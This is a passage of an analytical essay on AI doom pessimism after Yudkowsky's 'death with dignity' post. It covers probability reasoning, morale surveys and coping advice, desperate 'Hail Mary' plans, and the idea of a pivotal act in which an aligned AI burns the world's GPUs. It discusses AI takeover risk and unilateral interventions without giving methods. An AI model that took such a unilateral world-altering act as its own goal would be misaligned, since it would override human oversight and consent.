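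Her overall gain is about 0.55 bits, even though she adds a full bit whichever model is true. The overall gain in bits isn't an average of the gains under each model, so two people who agree on a project's value under every model may report different overall gains.

One commenter on the dignity post pointed out that a person who cares about probability should therefore favor work that succeeds if their model is wrong and humanity is nearer the middle of the curve. Scoring each model's log-odds separately gives no reason to favor such work.

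The researcher ends up working mostly for futures she doesn't expect, but she has multiplied the benefit in those futures by their probability. She would change her mind if there were a large enough opportunity to help under the grim model. This makes her different from the schemer in Yudkowsky's post, though her reasoning can sound like the comfortable improbabilities he warned against.

The calculation also affects which work to choose. Garrabrant, like Yudkowsky, thinks a pessimist's best hope is that their own worldview is somehow wrong. If it is, it would be especially bad for them to act on it by taking large risks on humanity's behalf. A project that helps under the hopeful model and does no harm under the grim one is therefore usually a better choice than the reverse.

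Some people think humanity is already in the middle of the curve. *Success without dignity* argues that things could go many different ways and that luck might be enough to avoid an AI takeover, so extra effort is most valuable now. It puts the burden of proof on those who think luck can't be enough. Someone who holds this view could agree with Yudkowsky about how many bits a project is worth, but would expect each bit to add far more to the probability of survival than Yudkowsky would.

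### Tiny chances and personal sacrifice

Measuring gains in bits can make almost any improvement sound worthwhile. Rob Bensinger pointed out that if hard work raised humanity's chance from one in 10^(10^100) to five times that, the work would obviously not be worth doing. Yet it would count as a gain of 2.3 bits, the same as raising the chance from 1% to almost 5%. Anyone deciding how much of their life to give up has to convert the bits back into probability.

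The extreme case resembles Pascal's mugging, a philosophical puzzle in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens something unimaginably terrible if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but if the threatened harm is large enough, multiplying it by the tiny chance that he is telling the truth will seem to justify paying. Speyer's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a secular winter solstice gathering, applies the puzzle to people who expect to fail. Critics have often accused AI safety advocates of this kind of reasoning. Speyer thinks this is unfair, because no major advocate argued that AI was worth worrying about however unlikely the danger. But if survival becomes so improbable that people need logarithms to express it, then appealing to how wonderful the future could be relies on the same reasoning as paying the mugger, with a utopia in place of the threat.

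A small probability alone does not create the problem. Speyer puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at around one in a hundred million, and wearing a seatbelt is still sensible. However, work on AI may take a career, while putting on a seatbelt takes two seconds.

Years before the dignity post, in a passage that Bensinger quoted in the discussion, Yudkowsky rejected the practice of multiplying tiny probabilities by huge impacts because something with a better chance of an equally large effect should always be available. He applied this to whole lines of effort. He saw nothing wrong with giving one more dollar to a promising project, even though it will always have a tiny effect on the project's chance of success. In his view, giving becomes a form of Pascal's wager only when the entire route to a good outcome has a tiny probability.

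By that test, a literal reading of the post's "0%" looks uncomfortable, because Yudkowsky says the entire route is nearly hopeless. Bensinger answered that the rule is for choosing among ways to protect the future. It is a reason to work on engineered pandemics before supervolcanoes, but not a reason to abandon the future and watch television because the best option has only a 1% chance. He made up the 1% figure as an example of very bad odds that still clearly justify the effort.

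The size of the number therefore matters, and the post doesn't give it. Both 0.4% and one in a trillion round to zero, but only the first is an ordinary long shot, while the second is a case of Pascal's mugging. A very low figure also requires great confidence. Speyer asks whether people's odds would be so low if they could think clearly about everything they know, given how much is still unknown. Someone who would give humanity a 40% chance if their model were wrong can't reach an overall estimate of one in a million unless they think the chance of being wrong is below one in 400,000. Hardly anyone can justify that much confidence in a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

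Suppose a more typical pessimist thinks that 10,000 people could together raise humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 3%. Each would add, on average, two chances in a million. Someone with fifty years left to live would gain about 53 minutes of expected life from their own contribution, so nobody should give up a career for it out of self-interest. But counted across everyone now alive, that one person's contribution would save an expected 16,000 lives.

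How much a person should sacrifice for that depends on how much they care about strangers, and readers of the post disagreed sharply about the answer. One argued that when people have no meaningful expectation of success, it is more dignified to get whatever other value they can from their remaining time than to keep working on the problem. Bensinger replied that this would make sense if the whole long-term future mattered only ten or even a thousand times as much as a few years of pleasant experiences. He thought the difference was so much larger that giving up was an "arithmetic error".

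Another researcher thought the error was in the theory of value. They would not submit to a year of torture to raise the chance of a good future by an astronomically small amount. They put the chance of success at about 30%, and might have abandoned alignment research if they had shared Yudkowsky's apparent estimates. Bensinger said he would easily accept a year of torture to create ten planets' worth of thriving civilizations, or would at least take a pill that gave him the resolve. The researcher doubted that Bensinger would take the pill, and suspected that people talk about lacking resolve to explain away the difference between what they say they value and what they choose. The researcher would choose their own child over an intergalactic network of civilizations they would never hear from.

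A third reader would accept suffering to save ten existing civilizations but not to create ten new ones, because they think nobody is harmed by never being born. This view excludes possible future people, who account for most of the enormous numbers in the calculation, but still includes the eight billion people already alive.

*Puzzles for some* illustrates the problems with refusing all such trades. In its puzzle, each ticket a person takes multiplies the years of life on offer by ten and adds a 0.1% risk of immediate death. Refusing any one ticket seems timid, since the extra risk is so small and the reward so large. But someone who keeps accepting will soon have taken 5,000 tickets, with less than a 1% chance of being alive to enjoy the reward. A person therefore has to stop at some point, but no particular ticket seems like the right one to refuse.

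Most people considering work on AI don't have to settle this. They are choosing between jobs, and may give up some salary and peace of mind. At a 1% chance of survival, or even 0.1%, a modest concern for other people justifies that sacrifice. It would not justify a year of torture, except perhaps to people who, like Bensinger, place enormous value on possible future civilizations.

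## Whether the stance demoralizes people

The dignity post immediately upset some readers. One wrote that it "literally brought me to tears", and others worried that it would discourage people the field needed. If they were right, the proposal undermined its own purpose of keeping people working.

The charge that the stance demoralizes people covers several possible harms. Some readers may despair because they now believe that everyone will probably die. A gentler slogan wouldn't change that belief, and those who reached it themselves need a way to live with it. Others may have held the belief for years and coped well until the word "dignity" made them think of a deathbed. New wording would help only this group. Still others may never have examined the arguments, and may despair because someone they admire has despaired. If they took their forecast from Yudkowsky, they need to form their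 own.

A person can also be upset by a forecast without losing the will to work, and might change careers because of it.

It is hard to tell whether Yudkowsky's post demoralized readers, because they might have felt worse by the end of April 2022 even without it. In *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, a short LessWrong post from that month, Ruby noted that Yudkowsky's post and a run of impressive results from AI laboratories had arrived within the same two weeks. Google had announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI had released DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions.

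### What readers reported

The reader who cried guessed that perhaps 10–40% of AI researchers were hurt "pretty badly" by thinking about doom, but admitted not knowing much about their states of mind. But another reader, after reading the dignity post and a report on an unsolved alignment problem, concluded that nobody knew what to do and decided to start working on alignment. A third had the same experience and reoriented their life. Someone replied and predicted that the post would strongly demotivate other people and could harm them psychologically.

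The leading researcher who complained to Ladish about Yudkowsky's constant criticism is a more worrying case, because this person was already working on the problem. But the report is secondhand, and a kinder name for the strategy would not have helped, since the complaint was about the criticism.

The best evidence about the effect of the word "dignity" comes from an exchange on the EA Forum. A reader told Rob Bensinger that it was upsetting to keep running into "dignity" and "undignified", most recently in a post by Soares. Bensinger apologized and said he thought the phrase might motivate some people and be extremely demotivating for others, in which case no wording would suit everyone. He suggested that somebody explain how to set a browser to replace the word with something sillier, but he wasn't sure that people who valued the word should stop using it. The reader thought this depended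 on the purpose, since a phrase that helps someone explain how they cope may be a poor choice for outreach.

The browser trick would also work as a rough test of whether the wording or the forecast makes a reader feel hopeless. A reader who still felt hopeless after the word was removed would know that the forecast was the problem.

Several comments show people accepting Yudkowsky's forecast on trust. One reader wrote that if he and MIRI considered this the likeliest course of events, "then that's what I think is the mainline scenario", because their reasoning had always seemed so good. A layperson who replied to the *Quick Guide* was more troubled by relying on such trust. The apparent majority on LessWrong seemed to be telling this person to quit their job and borrow money for an advanced degree in machine learning, and the layperson couldn't judge whether the majority was right. Others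 answered that grants were available and that plenty of useful jobs needed no such degree, which addressed the loans but didn't help the layperson check the forecast.

Another commenter considered Yudkowsky an outlier even among people who worked on AI safety, and saw little reason to trust his estimate over those of experts such as Paul Christiano. The commenter had the impression that LessWrong users had typically gone from being fairly worried to putting the chance of disaster above 40%, mostly because of Yudkowsky's cultural influence. If so, some readers were distressed by an estimate they had no independent reason to believe.

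Comments like these can show that a reaction exists, but not how common it is. Suppose the post discourages 300 readers and inspires 100. If one in a hundred of the discouraged readers comments and one in ten of the inspired ones does, the thread will contain three discouraged comments and ten inspired ones. Someone who gives up on the subject may never return to comment. The bias could also run the other way, if distressed people write to ask for help while contented ones get on with their work.

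Early reactions may not last, either. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, remembers feeling a high when she first became convinced that humanity might face extinction. She felt she had learned something important and had a chance to act on it. Therapists who treat people in this field told her that the experience is common, and that a chronic, low-grade sense of emergency can follow. So a reader who felt inspired in April 2022 might have been exhausted by the following spring.

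### What a survey found

In a 2021 survey, Bensinger asked researchers for probabilities of disaster but not how they were coping. Stronger evidence on morale comes from *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (July 2026), Rodriguez's interview with Greenberg, who runs a website of psychological tools. Greenberg's team had surveyed people who work on extinction risks, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. The number who answered each question ranged from about 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

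| Problem people reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Difficulties with other people | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent chose six problems from the list. Of the respondents, 52% said such problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Greenberg describes them as struggling but still functioning, and few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

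Hopelessness and fear of death are near the bottom of this list, which suggests that grim forecasts are not the main cause of low morale. The most common problem is one that overworked people in other professions also have. With around 80 respondents, chance could move each figure by about ten percentage points, which is too little to explain a gap of almost forty.

This is weak evidence, though, because people with psychological problems had more reason to answer, and those who had already quit in despair were unlikely to receive the questions. The sample also mixed people who expect extinction with people who work on factory farming. Greenberg reported no breakdown by p(doom), so we can't tell from the figures whether pessimists fare worse than optimists.

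There was no comparison group either. One commenter on the results used an AI model to look for similar figures for early-career academics. In a survey by the journal *Nature*, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, and a pooled analysis of studies of doctoral students found significant symptoms of depression in 24%. The questions differed, but the numbers are close to Greenberg's, even though most academics don't think their field threatens their lives. The commenter warned that people in AI safety might find it flattering to blame their distress on the importance of their work when long hours and competition for status would explain much of it.

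Somebody objected that AI safety has plenty of money, while academia is notorious for poor pay and insecure jobs. The commenter replied that many newcomers to AI safety live on fellowships that last a few months, then have to apply for another. When one large fellowship program followed up with 18 of its alumni after five months, about a sixth were unemployed. A steady job might improve these people's morale more than any change in how the field talks about doom.

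People who work closely with the AI safety field disagree about what causes its mental health problems. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, an EA Forum post, blames lack of hope rather than overwork, based on what its writer had seen. A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety wrote in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* that their problems go well beyond "doomerism". In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a university organizer who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, an office shared by many AI safety groups, reports a fair amount of burnout. None of them counted cases, and a therapist mostly sees people who are already struggling, so their clients may not be typical of the field.

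Even a strong correlation between pessimism and depression wouldn't show which causes the other. Ruby observes in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* that expecting doom can make people depressed, and that depression makes all their predictions more pessimistic. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* suggests two checks. If people feel hopeless about everything, including plans unrelated to AI, a mood problem is probably affecting their forecast. They can also check whether their mood and their view of AI changed together.

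One anecdote suggests that surroundings can matter a lot to morale. An essayist met a doctoral student who thought AI would kill him. The people in his laboratory treated the idea as science fiction, which left him lonely and feeling "a bit crazy". A year later he had quit the doctorate and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him.

An experiment could separate the possible harms. Researchers could give randomly chosen readers the same forecast with or without the language of dignity, and with or without Yudkowsky's name on it, then check months later who was still working. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share who keep working, they would need about 1,600 people in each group. One estimate from 2025 put the full-time staff of all self-described AI safety organizations at only about 1,100. Detecting a fall of twenty points would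 take only about 90 people per group, but most people in the field have already heard the phrase. Nobody has run such an experiment, so it remains unproven whether the stance demoralizes or motivates people on balance.

### Advice for people who expect doom

Readers wanted help long before there was any data. Ruby wrote the *Quick Guide* within about two weeks of the dignity post, and Scammell and DivineMango told readers of their 2023 collection to start with it. Much of its advice suits people who were alarmed because someone else was. Ruby asked them to work out what they themselves expected before reacting, and pointed out that there was no consensus on p(doom). He leaned toward Yudkowsky's view, but only because he knew more of the reasoning behind it. He told readers they might need weeks or months to absorb the news, and that nobody expected AGI that week, so they had time to think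 before acting.

One reader found it hard to form their own view because they thought reading the right blogs could make them just as alarmed about climate change, hyperinflation or animal suffering. They had learned to distrust their reaction to a persuasive writer and weren't sure how to get past this. Ruby's advice is still right for such a reader, but following it may take months of study, and they need some way to live in the meantime.

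Three years later, the *Slow Guide* focused on painful feelings. Ruby opposes changing a feeling through self-deception, but this rule is hard to apply when people change only what they pay attention to. He accepts gratitude journaling, because it adds good things to a person's view without hiding the bad ones. He rejects drugs and addictive video games, which help people avoid looking at the bad ones. He argues that someone who believes in doom but never thinks about it may be no better off than someone who doesn't believe in it. He still recommends sleep, friends, hobbies and playful thinking, partly because people work badly without them.

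Ruby also gives a reason why aiming for dignity could protect morale. He recalls Yudkowsky saying that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. Nobody who expects doom can feel that about survival, but a researcher might have a 70% chance of finishing a useful experiment, and so of earning a little dignity. Ruby wasn't certain where he had read the remark, and the 70% seems to be a guess, but the explanation is plausible. Aiming for dignity would then help people who already share the forecast, but not those who were content until they heard it.

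A commenter thought that Ruby's strictness might itself do harm, because someone who feels obliged to keep looking at doom can slip into a kind of moral obsession, with mental rituals to make sure they never stop believing. The commenter proposed an exercise modeled on a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which the person spends a few minutes in private imagining that p(doom) is close to zero. This would break Ruby's rule only if the belief outlasted the exercise. For a person who can't stop thinking about extinction, that risk seems smaller than the risk of going on as before.

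In *Here's the Exit* (2022), a LessWrong writer called Valentine argued that distress often leads people to fear AI, rather than the reverse. In this account, people carry some older pain in their bodies, and fear of AI gives them something dramatic to attend to instead. Valentine compared this to alcoholism, in which a drinker numbs a feeling that seems intolerable and never deals with its cause. Getting sober means facing the original pain until the urge to escape it fades. Valentine saw basically no point in someone working on AI risk while this pattern still controlled them.

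Some readers recognized themselves in Valentine's essay. One said it would once have been tremendously good advice for them, and that they still thought AI might kill everyone. Others said their inner lives were nothing like what the essay described, and objected to Valentine calling people who felt stressed about AI "hallucinating". One stopped reading because the essay made them feel awful and helpless. Another pointed out that people have done almost all good and important work while still sorting out their emotions, and several warned that people can get as stuck in healing as in worrying.

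Valentine's theory is probably true of only some people, so it is a poor reason to tell everyone to stop. It does describe a group whose distress neither better wording nor better odds would relieve, because they were distressed before they heard of AI and would otherwise be distressed about something else. One commenter had seen the same thing in friends who blamed their depression on the state of the environment and so never sought treatment.

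Environmental activists have also tried to deal with burnout collectively. A member of Scientist Rebellion, a group of climate protesters, told readers of the dignity post that despair had become a primary threat to the group's activism. The group responded with training, events and teams devoted to the problem, and asked its members which useful tasks they found most sustainable. The activist gave no figures but said this was working, and that people had not needed optimism to find the kind of hope that leads to action. If that is right, a movement can tell its members how bad the situation is and still look after them.

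### Yudkowsky on staying sane

Yudkowsky described how he copes in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, published on 7 December 2025. One of his three methods is refusing to make the end of the world a story about himself. Another draws on his work as a novelist. He considers going mad in the face of doom a cliché that a bad writer would choose for a character, so he declines to write himself that way. He says he began making such choices at about age nine.

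His other method is to decide to stay sane. He thinks the brain stores some plans in a form that feels like prediction. On a morning when he can't get up, he can picture himself getting out of bed in a few moments and let the picture turn into movement. He does this without persuading himself that he is likely to get up, since he keeps his real forecasts separate from what would be useful to believe. He also avoids storing a picture of himself falling apart at bad news. People who keep telling themselves that a breakdown would be only natural, he argues, are liable to have one.

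If he is right about this, how people deliver bad news matters. A writer who says that humanity will probably die, and adds that nobody could bear to know this, is also telling readers how to react. One commenter blamed social media for telling people that they ought to feel traumatized. Yudkowsky's own 2022 post offered readers a way to carry on, but it also let those who couldn't face the forecast treat it as an April Fools' joke.

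Yudkowsky expected almost nobody to be able to copy his methods, and he said they were not meant for problems with a chemical cause, for which he recommended medication if it works. Some readers replied that they had used similar tricks for years. One had asked a friend with anorexia whether she had considered not being anorexic, and two weeks later she thanked him for helping to cure her. The reader expected the same question to be useless to more than 95% of people in her position, and Yudkowsky's advice may also fail to help most people.

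Another reader thought the essay had skipped the hard part, which is that people may not know how to respond sanely when the world is ending, especially if their sense of purpose depended on leaving something behind. Yudkowsky answered that they could start with "Stay still, die quietly", which was already better than going crazy, and replace it whenever they thought of a better plan. This advice sets a minimum for conduct but offers little help with misery. He called how to avoid feeling terrible an "incredibly different" question and claimed no great expertise in it. Being less reluctant to spend money had helped him, as had beginning a romance on the understanding that everyone might die soon, which let him worry less about preserving it and have more fun.

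### Turning 20, and being told it will be OK

Two weeks after Yudkowsky's essay, the student Parv Mahajan published *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* (2025). Over one semester, Mahajan had watched the AI model Claude go from not understanding the homework to solving it easily. Mahajan stopped going to lectures, worked until unable to form a sentence, and for months would cry on seeing a leaf or a building because it might not last. Mahajan felt the work was extremely urgent, even though any personal effect on the risk would almost certainly "round down to zero".

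That is close to the problem Yudkowsky described in 2022, but Mahajan never mentions dignity. The distress came from watching AI improve and from loneliness, which Mahajan blamed partly on other things in life and partly on having few people nearby who took the subject seriously. Mahajan kept working despite the distress, felt lucky to be alive at such an important time, and thought it would be a shame to waste the chance on anything less important. Friends said Mahajan looked happier than they had seen Mahajan in months.

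Other young readers recognized the mood but reacted differently. A 15-year-old wondered whether to prepare for exams that might soon be irrelevant. A 24-year-old software engineer had given up planning for their thirties and now just worked on whatever was interesting. One reader about to turn 20 was mostly thrilled to be alive, presumably in part because they thought complete extinction very unlikely.

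One commenter argued that morale directly affects humanity's chances of survival. People who think alike tend to get discouraged for the same reasons, so if one capable person gives up because their contribution looks negligible, many others probably will too, including the few whose work might have been decisive. Nobody knows in advance who those few are. This is a good reason for the field to care about morale, but it can also make a tired person feel guilty for being discouraged.

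Boaz Barak, a computer science professor who also works on alignment at OpenAI, read the essay and its comments and became concerned about the young people there. He replied with *You will be OK*, to which he added a clarification on 1 January 2026. He advises people who face a probability *X* of a doom they can't influence to focus on the remaining 1 − *X*. Americans and Russians lived this way during the Cold War, under a real threat of nuclear destruction. Where people have some control, he advises them to take sensible precautions, as they do with seatbelts, and then stop dwelling on the danger.

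The logic is sound when a choice makes no difference in the futures that end in doom. Suppose a student is choosing between two courses that would be worth the same to her if the world ended. She can ignore those futures when choosing, whether *X* is 5% or 95%. The logic works less well for choices between the present and the distant future. If she has a 50% chance of dying before she retires, a dollar in her pension is only half as likely to be useful to her, while a dollar spent on a holiday next month is almost unaffected.

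Barak asks people only to live from day to day as if things will be fine, without changing their estimate of the risk. This is different from adopting one of Yudkowsky's comfortable improbabilities, though it can sound similar. Barak predicts that AI will most likely improve life enormously for most people, but says he might be wrong. A person who thinks doom far more likely can reject his prediction and still follow most of his advice. It would be dangerous if they carried the assumption into their work and planned for AI as though it were safe. Barak says even people whose job is to reduce the risk, as his partly is, shouldn't spend all their time worrying about it, because worry makes them worse at the job.

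Many readers objected to Barak's title, which expressed more certainty than anyone could have. He conceded that it would have been more accurate to say that readers will most likely be OK and should usually act on that assumption. Another critic suspected that AI companies attract unusually optimistic people.

The most forceful reply came from someone who works at MIRI. Barak had repeatedly said the future was unclear, and this critic answered that for young people the uncertainty was "the heart of the problem". The critic argued that they can prepare for a bad economy, but not for every possibility between slow change and the end of human work, especially without savings. They can't rely on experts either, because equally distinguished ones make wildly different predictions. The critic also found it hard to take comfort from someone who earned a lot of money from the technology they feared.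 After several exchanges, Barak said he understood the point better, and the critic was glad they had cleared so much up.

The objection about experts applies to gloomy forecasts as much as to cheerful ones. A student who lost hope because Yudkowsky had none could regain it on hearing that Barak is optimistic, without learning anything more about AI. She would probably lose it again the next time a respected person changed their mind.

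## Whether pessimism licenses reckless gambles

Expecting doom can make people reckless as well as discouraged. Someone who believes everyone will probably die anyway may feel they have nothing to lose by trying a desperate plan.

Arithmetic seems to support this feeling. Imagine a plan that either saves humanity or destroys whatever chance of survival it had. If that chance was 40%, the plan is worth trying only if it is more than 40% likely to work, but if it was 0.1%, anything above one in a thousand is enough. Moral objections seem to weaken as well, because the pessimist expects the people and institutions that the plan would harm to have only a few years left.

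Football fans call such a gamble a Hail Mary, after the long, desperate pass a losing team throws when ordinary play can no longer win. In a LessWrong discussion of American football tactics, one reader said a team thirty points behind should usually protect its best players from injury and let the clock run out. The writer who started the discussion agreed that teams rarely need to win at all costs, but saw the situation in the dignity post as an exception. The writer thought other considerations "pale in comparison" when there are perhaps ten years left.

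### The Hail Mary exchange

A commenter under the dignity post asked about strategies that people had previously rejected as too risky, adding that "A cornered rat should always fight". Yudkowsky asked whether these strategies would do much damage if they failed. He was more cheerful about desperate attempts whose failure wouldn't destroy the futures that still held some hope. The commenter admitted that most would do damage, but had some hope for widespread propaganda, including "no holds barred memetic warfare".

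The propaganda was supposed to make people cooperate, so that AI companies would form a cartel instead of racing, the world would stop making advanced chips, and society would shun researchers who made AI more capable. The commenter expected this to buy time, giving alignment research more chances to benefit from a lucky surprise, but not to save humanity by itself. When Yudkowsky asked about the odds, the commenter conceded they were low and admitted to being poorly calibrated on probabilities below 1%.

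Yudkowsky summed up the plan as doing something bad and then almost certainly dying even if it worked. He advised people at that point to "exhale, step back" and avoid damaging the reputations of those gathering resources and watching for a real opportunity. In his view, people who throw away their ethics imagine they must be gaining something by it.

Another reader asked whether the commenter could see that this meant dying with less dignity. The commenter replied that dignity exists only in human minds, while nature "grades us upon what happens, not how hard we try". The commenter concluded that people should break ethical rules for any plan that added even a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

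That threshold isn't absurd. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone is worth 80,000 lives in expectation, and many people would tell a lie to save that many. But someone who can't judge probabilities below 1% can't tell a gain a thousand times smaller from a loss of the same size.

One reader thought a plan that made life much worse might be worth considering if it secured the whole future, but obviously not if it gave humanity only three more years. The reader also guessed that a world able to agree to smash its computers could probably agree simply not to build AGI, which would require far less sacrifice.

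Yudkowsky did not reject every long shot. When the commenter also asked about enhancing human abilities, Yudkowsky doubted there was time but favored starting anyway because it seemed "a bit more dignified". Some of the commenter's other aims, such as restricting chips and ending the race between companies, resemble the international halt that MIRI later sought. But the commenter wanted to achieve them through manipulation, whereas MIRI relies on open argument and law.

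### Why desperate plans tend to backfire

One reader told the commenter that people's judgments about such small gains "systematically have the wrong sign", so that plans meant to help usually do harm. Yudkowsky's post suggests that this happens because a desperate person keeps inventing schemes until one looks good enough, and the scheme that looks best is often the one they have misjudged most.

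Suppose someone estimates the value of 1,000 worthless plans, with random errors that follow a bell curve. On average, the best-looking plan will seem more than three standard deviations better than doing nothing. If most of the plans are harmful rather than worthless, the best-looking one is probably harmful too. Considering more plans makes the problem worse, because the largest overestimate tends to grow.

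A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* argued that plans that do huge damage are much easier to think of than plans that solve the problem. If a harmful plan does ten times as much damage as a good plan does good, about 91% of the plans people act on must be good for them to break even. The commenter expected Ladish's advice to improve most readers' behavior, but worried that it might make some behave worse, and that "it doesn't take many" to do serious harm.

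Someone replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. That is limited comfort, since the cult killed more than a dozen people in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

The commenter's worry is close to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of many people can take an action that affects everybody. Suppose 1,000 people independently consider a harmful plan, and each has only a 0.5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is more than 99%. One person's mistake is enough, however sensible the others are.

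People can guard against reckless gambles by treating other people's restraint as evidence. Suppose ten people consider a plan that starts out as likely to be good as bad, and each judges such plans correctly 60% of the time. If nine reject it and one approves, the odds are about 26 to 1 that the nine are right. Their agreement counts for less if they all learned their views from the same source, but the person who approves still has a reason to stop and ask why nobody else has acted.

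A pessimist's gamble can also do damage in the futures where the pessimist is wrong. The researcher in an earlier example was 90% confident in a model in which humanity had a 0.1% chance of surviving, and 10% confident in one in which it had a 40% chance. Suppose a reckless plan would double the chance under the grim model, to 0.2%, but lower it from 40% to 38% under the hopeful one by discrediting people whose work would have succeeded. Weighted by the researcher's confidence, the plan adds 0.09 percentage points under the first model and subtracts 0.2 under the second, so it makes survival less likely overall.

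In the same example, the researcher's overall estimate of survival is 4.1%, so an all-or-nothing plan needs more than a 4.1% chance of working to be worth trying. The 0.1% threshold that made gambling look attractive would be right only for someone certain of the grim model. So Yudkowsky's warning about destroying the futures that still had hope is sound even for people who think those futures unlikely.

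A person therefore has very little reason to believe their own estimate of how much a desperate plan would help if they have just thought of it, have told nobody about it and expect it to help only slightly. This doesn't prove that every risky plan is bad.

### A rule or a calculation

In the dignity post, Yudkowsky argues that ethical restraint and good calculation lead to the same behavior. He imagines asking people to rob a bank and give the money to the poor. Some will immediately think of insurance costs, the chance of getting caught, and what would happen if everyone robbed banks for causes they believed in. Because they count all of these as consequences, they can judge actions by their consequences without concluding they should rob the bank.

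Other people count only the obvious consequence of robbery, that some poor people have more money. They conclude that consequentialism recommends robbery, and take this as an objection to consequentialism rather than a sign that they left something out. Yudkowsky tells these people to stop calculating expected utilities and ask informally what would be good or bad behavior. Otherwise, he says, they will resemble film villains whose grand schemes everyone in the audience knows will fail.

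Readers can't easily tell which group they belong to, and a person who has overlooked the harm in a plan will feel as confident as one who has checked for it. One reader concluded that thinking you have found a loophole is a sign you shouldn't trust your judgment.

Another commenter suspected that talk of "secondary effects and unintended consequences" was often an excuse. People who claim to care only about results may be uncomfortable with breaking a popular rule, so they look for bad side effects only until they find enough to justify keeping it. The commenter agreed that such rules are useful and that people should be very nervous about effects they can't foresee, but thought that someone who looks for side effects in this way has begun to follow rules for their own sake "without ever saying as much".

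This is a fair criticism of the post, which dwells on unforeseen harms and hardly mentions unforeseen benefits. The asymmetry between harm and rescue is a partial answer, since it gives people reason to expect mostly bad surprises. A better answer is to admit to following a rule and explain why. Yudkowsky did this years earlier in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, where he argued that people are prone to self-serving mistakes about when the greater good requires wrongdoing, and should therefore keep certain rules even when their own calculations favor breaking them.

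The dignity post is less firm. Yudkowsky says he won't do anything extreme and unethical "unless it would really actually save the world", and adds that no such options exist. He writes that "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure", which leaves open what he would do if an unethical act would succeed. He calls himself only a "relatively" safe person to be near, and tells readers not to take this as a promise to play nice.

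The imaginary questioner then mentions fans of Yudkowsky who seem less safe. Yudkowsky replies that he failed to teach them what he knows, and that he would have warned them not to try if he had understood this sooner. The post gives readers who are convinced they have found the exception many reasons for doubt, but it contains no outright prohibition.

### One group acting for everyone

MIRI's leaders had long discussed a "pivotal act", an intervention that might save the world. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that somebody would have to use an aligned AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was a system that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run large AI models. He didn't propose to do this, but used it to show roughly how powerful the system would have to be.

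In April 2022, the same month as the dignity post, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act has bad consequences. A laboratory that plans to impose its will on the world could give its rivals a reason to finish first and governments a reason to intervene, even if it never acts. The laboratory would also be relying on its own judgment that the act was necessary and safe, and nobody outside could correct a mistake.

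Critch did not deny that humanity might need to change course. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed that many people and institutions bring about the change through separate acts. He conceded that involving more people makes coordination harder, but thought this approach might be more practical in the end and require less extreme risk-taking.

The main counterargument is that a slow process may not finish in time. If rival laboratories are as close behind one another as Yudkowsky expects, an intervention has to stop all of them quickly. But a single laboratory doesn't have to carry it out, because governments acting together could also stop the laboratories, and governments already have courts, inspectors and some accountability to the public.

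The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether governments can act soon enough. In 2022, Yudkowsky had little hope that they could. MIRI's later campaign for a halt brought it closer to Critch on this point, since a treaty needs the consent of many institutions. But MIRI still wants the process to end in one decisive result.

### Asking governments to use force

In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the largest computing clusters, limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, participating states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He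 also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

Readers on the EA Forum disagreed about whether this followed from his forecast or showed how dangerous the forecast was. One critic, who considered bombing Chinese datacenters suicidal, thought the plan made sense for someone who put p(doom) above 99% but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. Another reader replied that the response would be roughly proportionate even at 10–20%, and asked people to do the calculation before rejecting it.

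In a simple version of that calculation, an enforced halt would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, and a nuclear war would kill half of humanity. Counting only people now alive, the halt would be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of nuclear war by more than 20 percentage points. If the halt had only a one in ten chance of working, the limit would be two points. The answer therefore depends on the policy's chance of success and the chance that a strike would start a war, as well as on p(doom).

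One reader pointed to two past airstrikes on another country's facilities that had not led to war, including Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. But the reader noted that the country attacked had no nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence about the consequences of a strike on China.

Some readers saw the article as exactly the kind of crude calculation the dignity post had warned against. A defender of the proposal answered that needing "international treaties with teeth" didn't make other extreme ideas acceptable, and pointed readers to the post's ethical warnings. A critic objected that strikes on countries that had never signed were not treaty enforcement. Someone else replied that a country that openly flouted the ban on biological weapons could also expect retaliation, whether or not it had signed, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come before any attack.

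Another reader argued that people whose forecasts are far from those of other experts should hesitate to take extreme actions on their own, because otherwise extreme things will happen even when most experts think them harmful. Recommending an extreme policy to governments is much less obviously wrong, since governments will also hear from experts with more typical views. Recommending policies instead of acting alone guards against the unilateralist's curse, because a thousand people can each propose a bad policy without any of them being able to carry it out.

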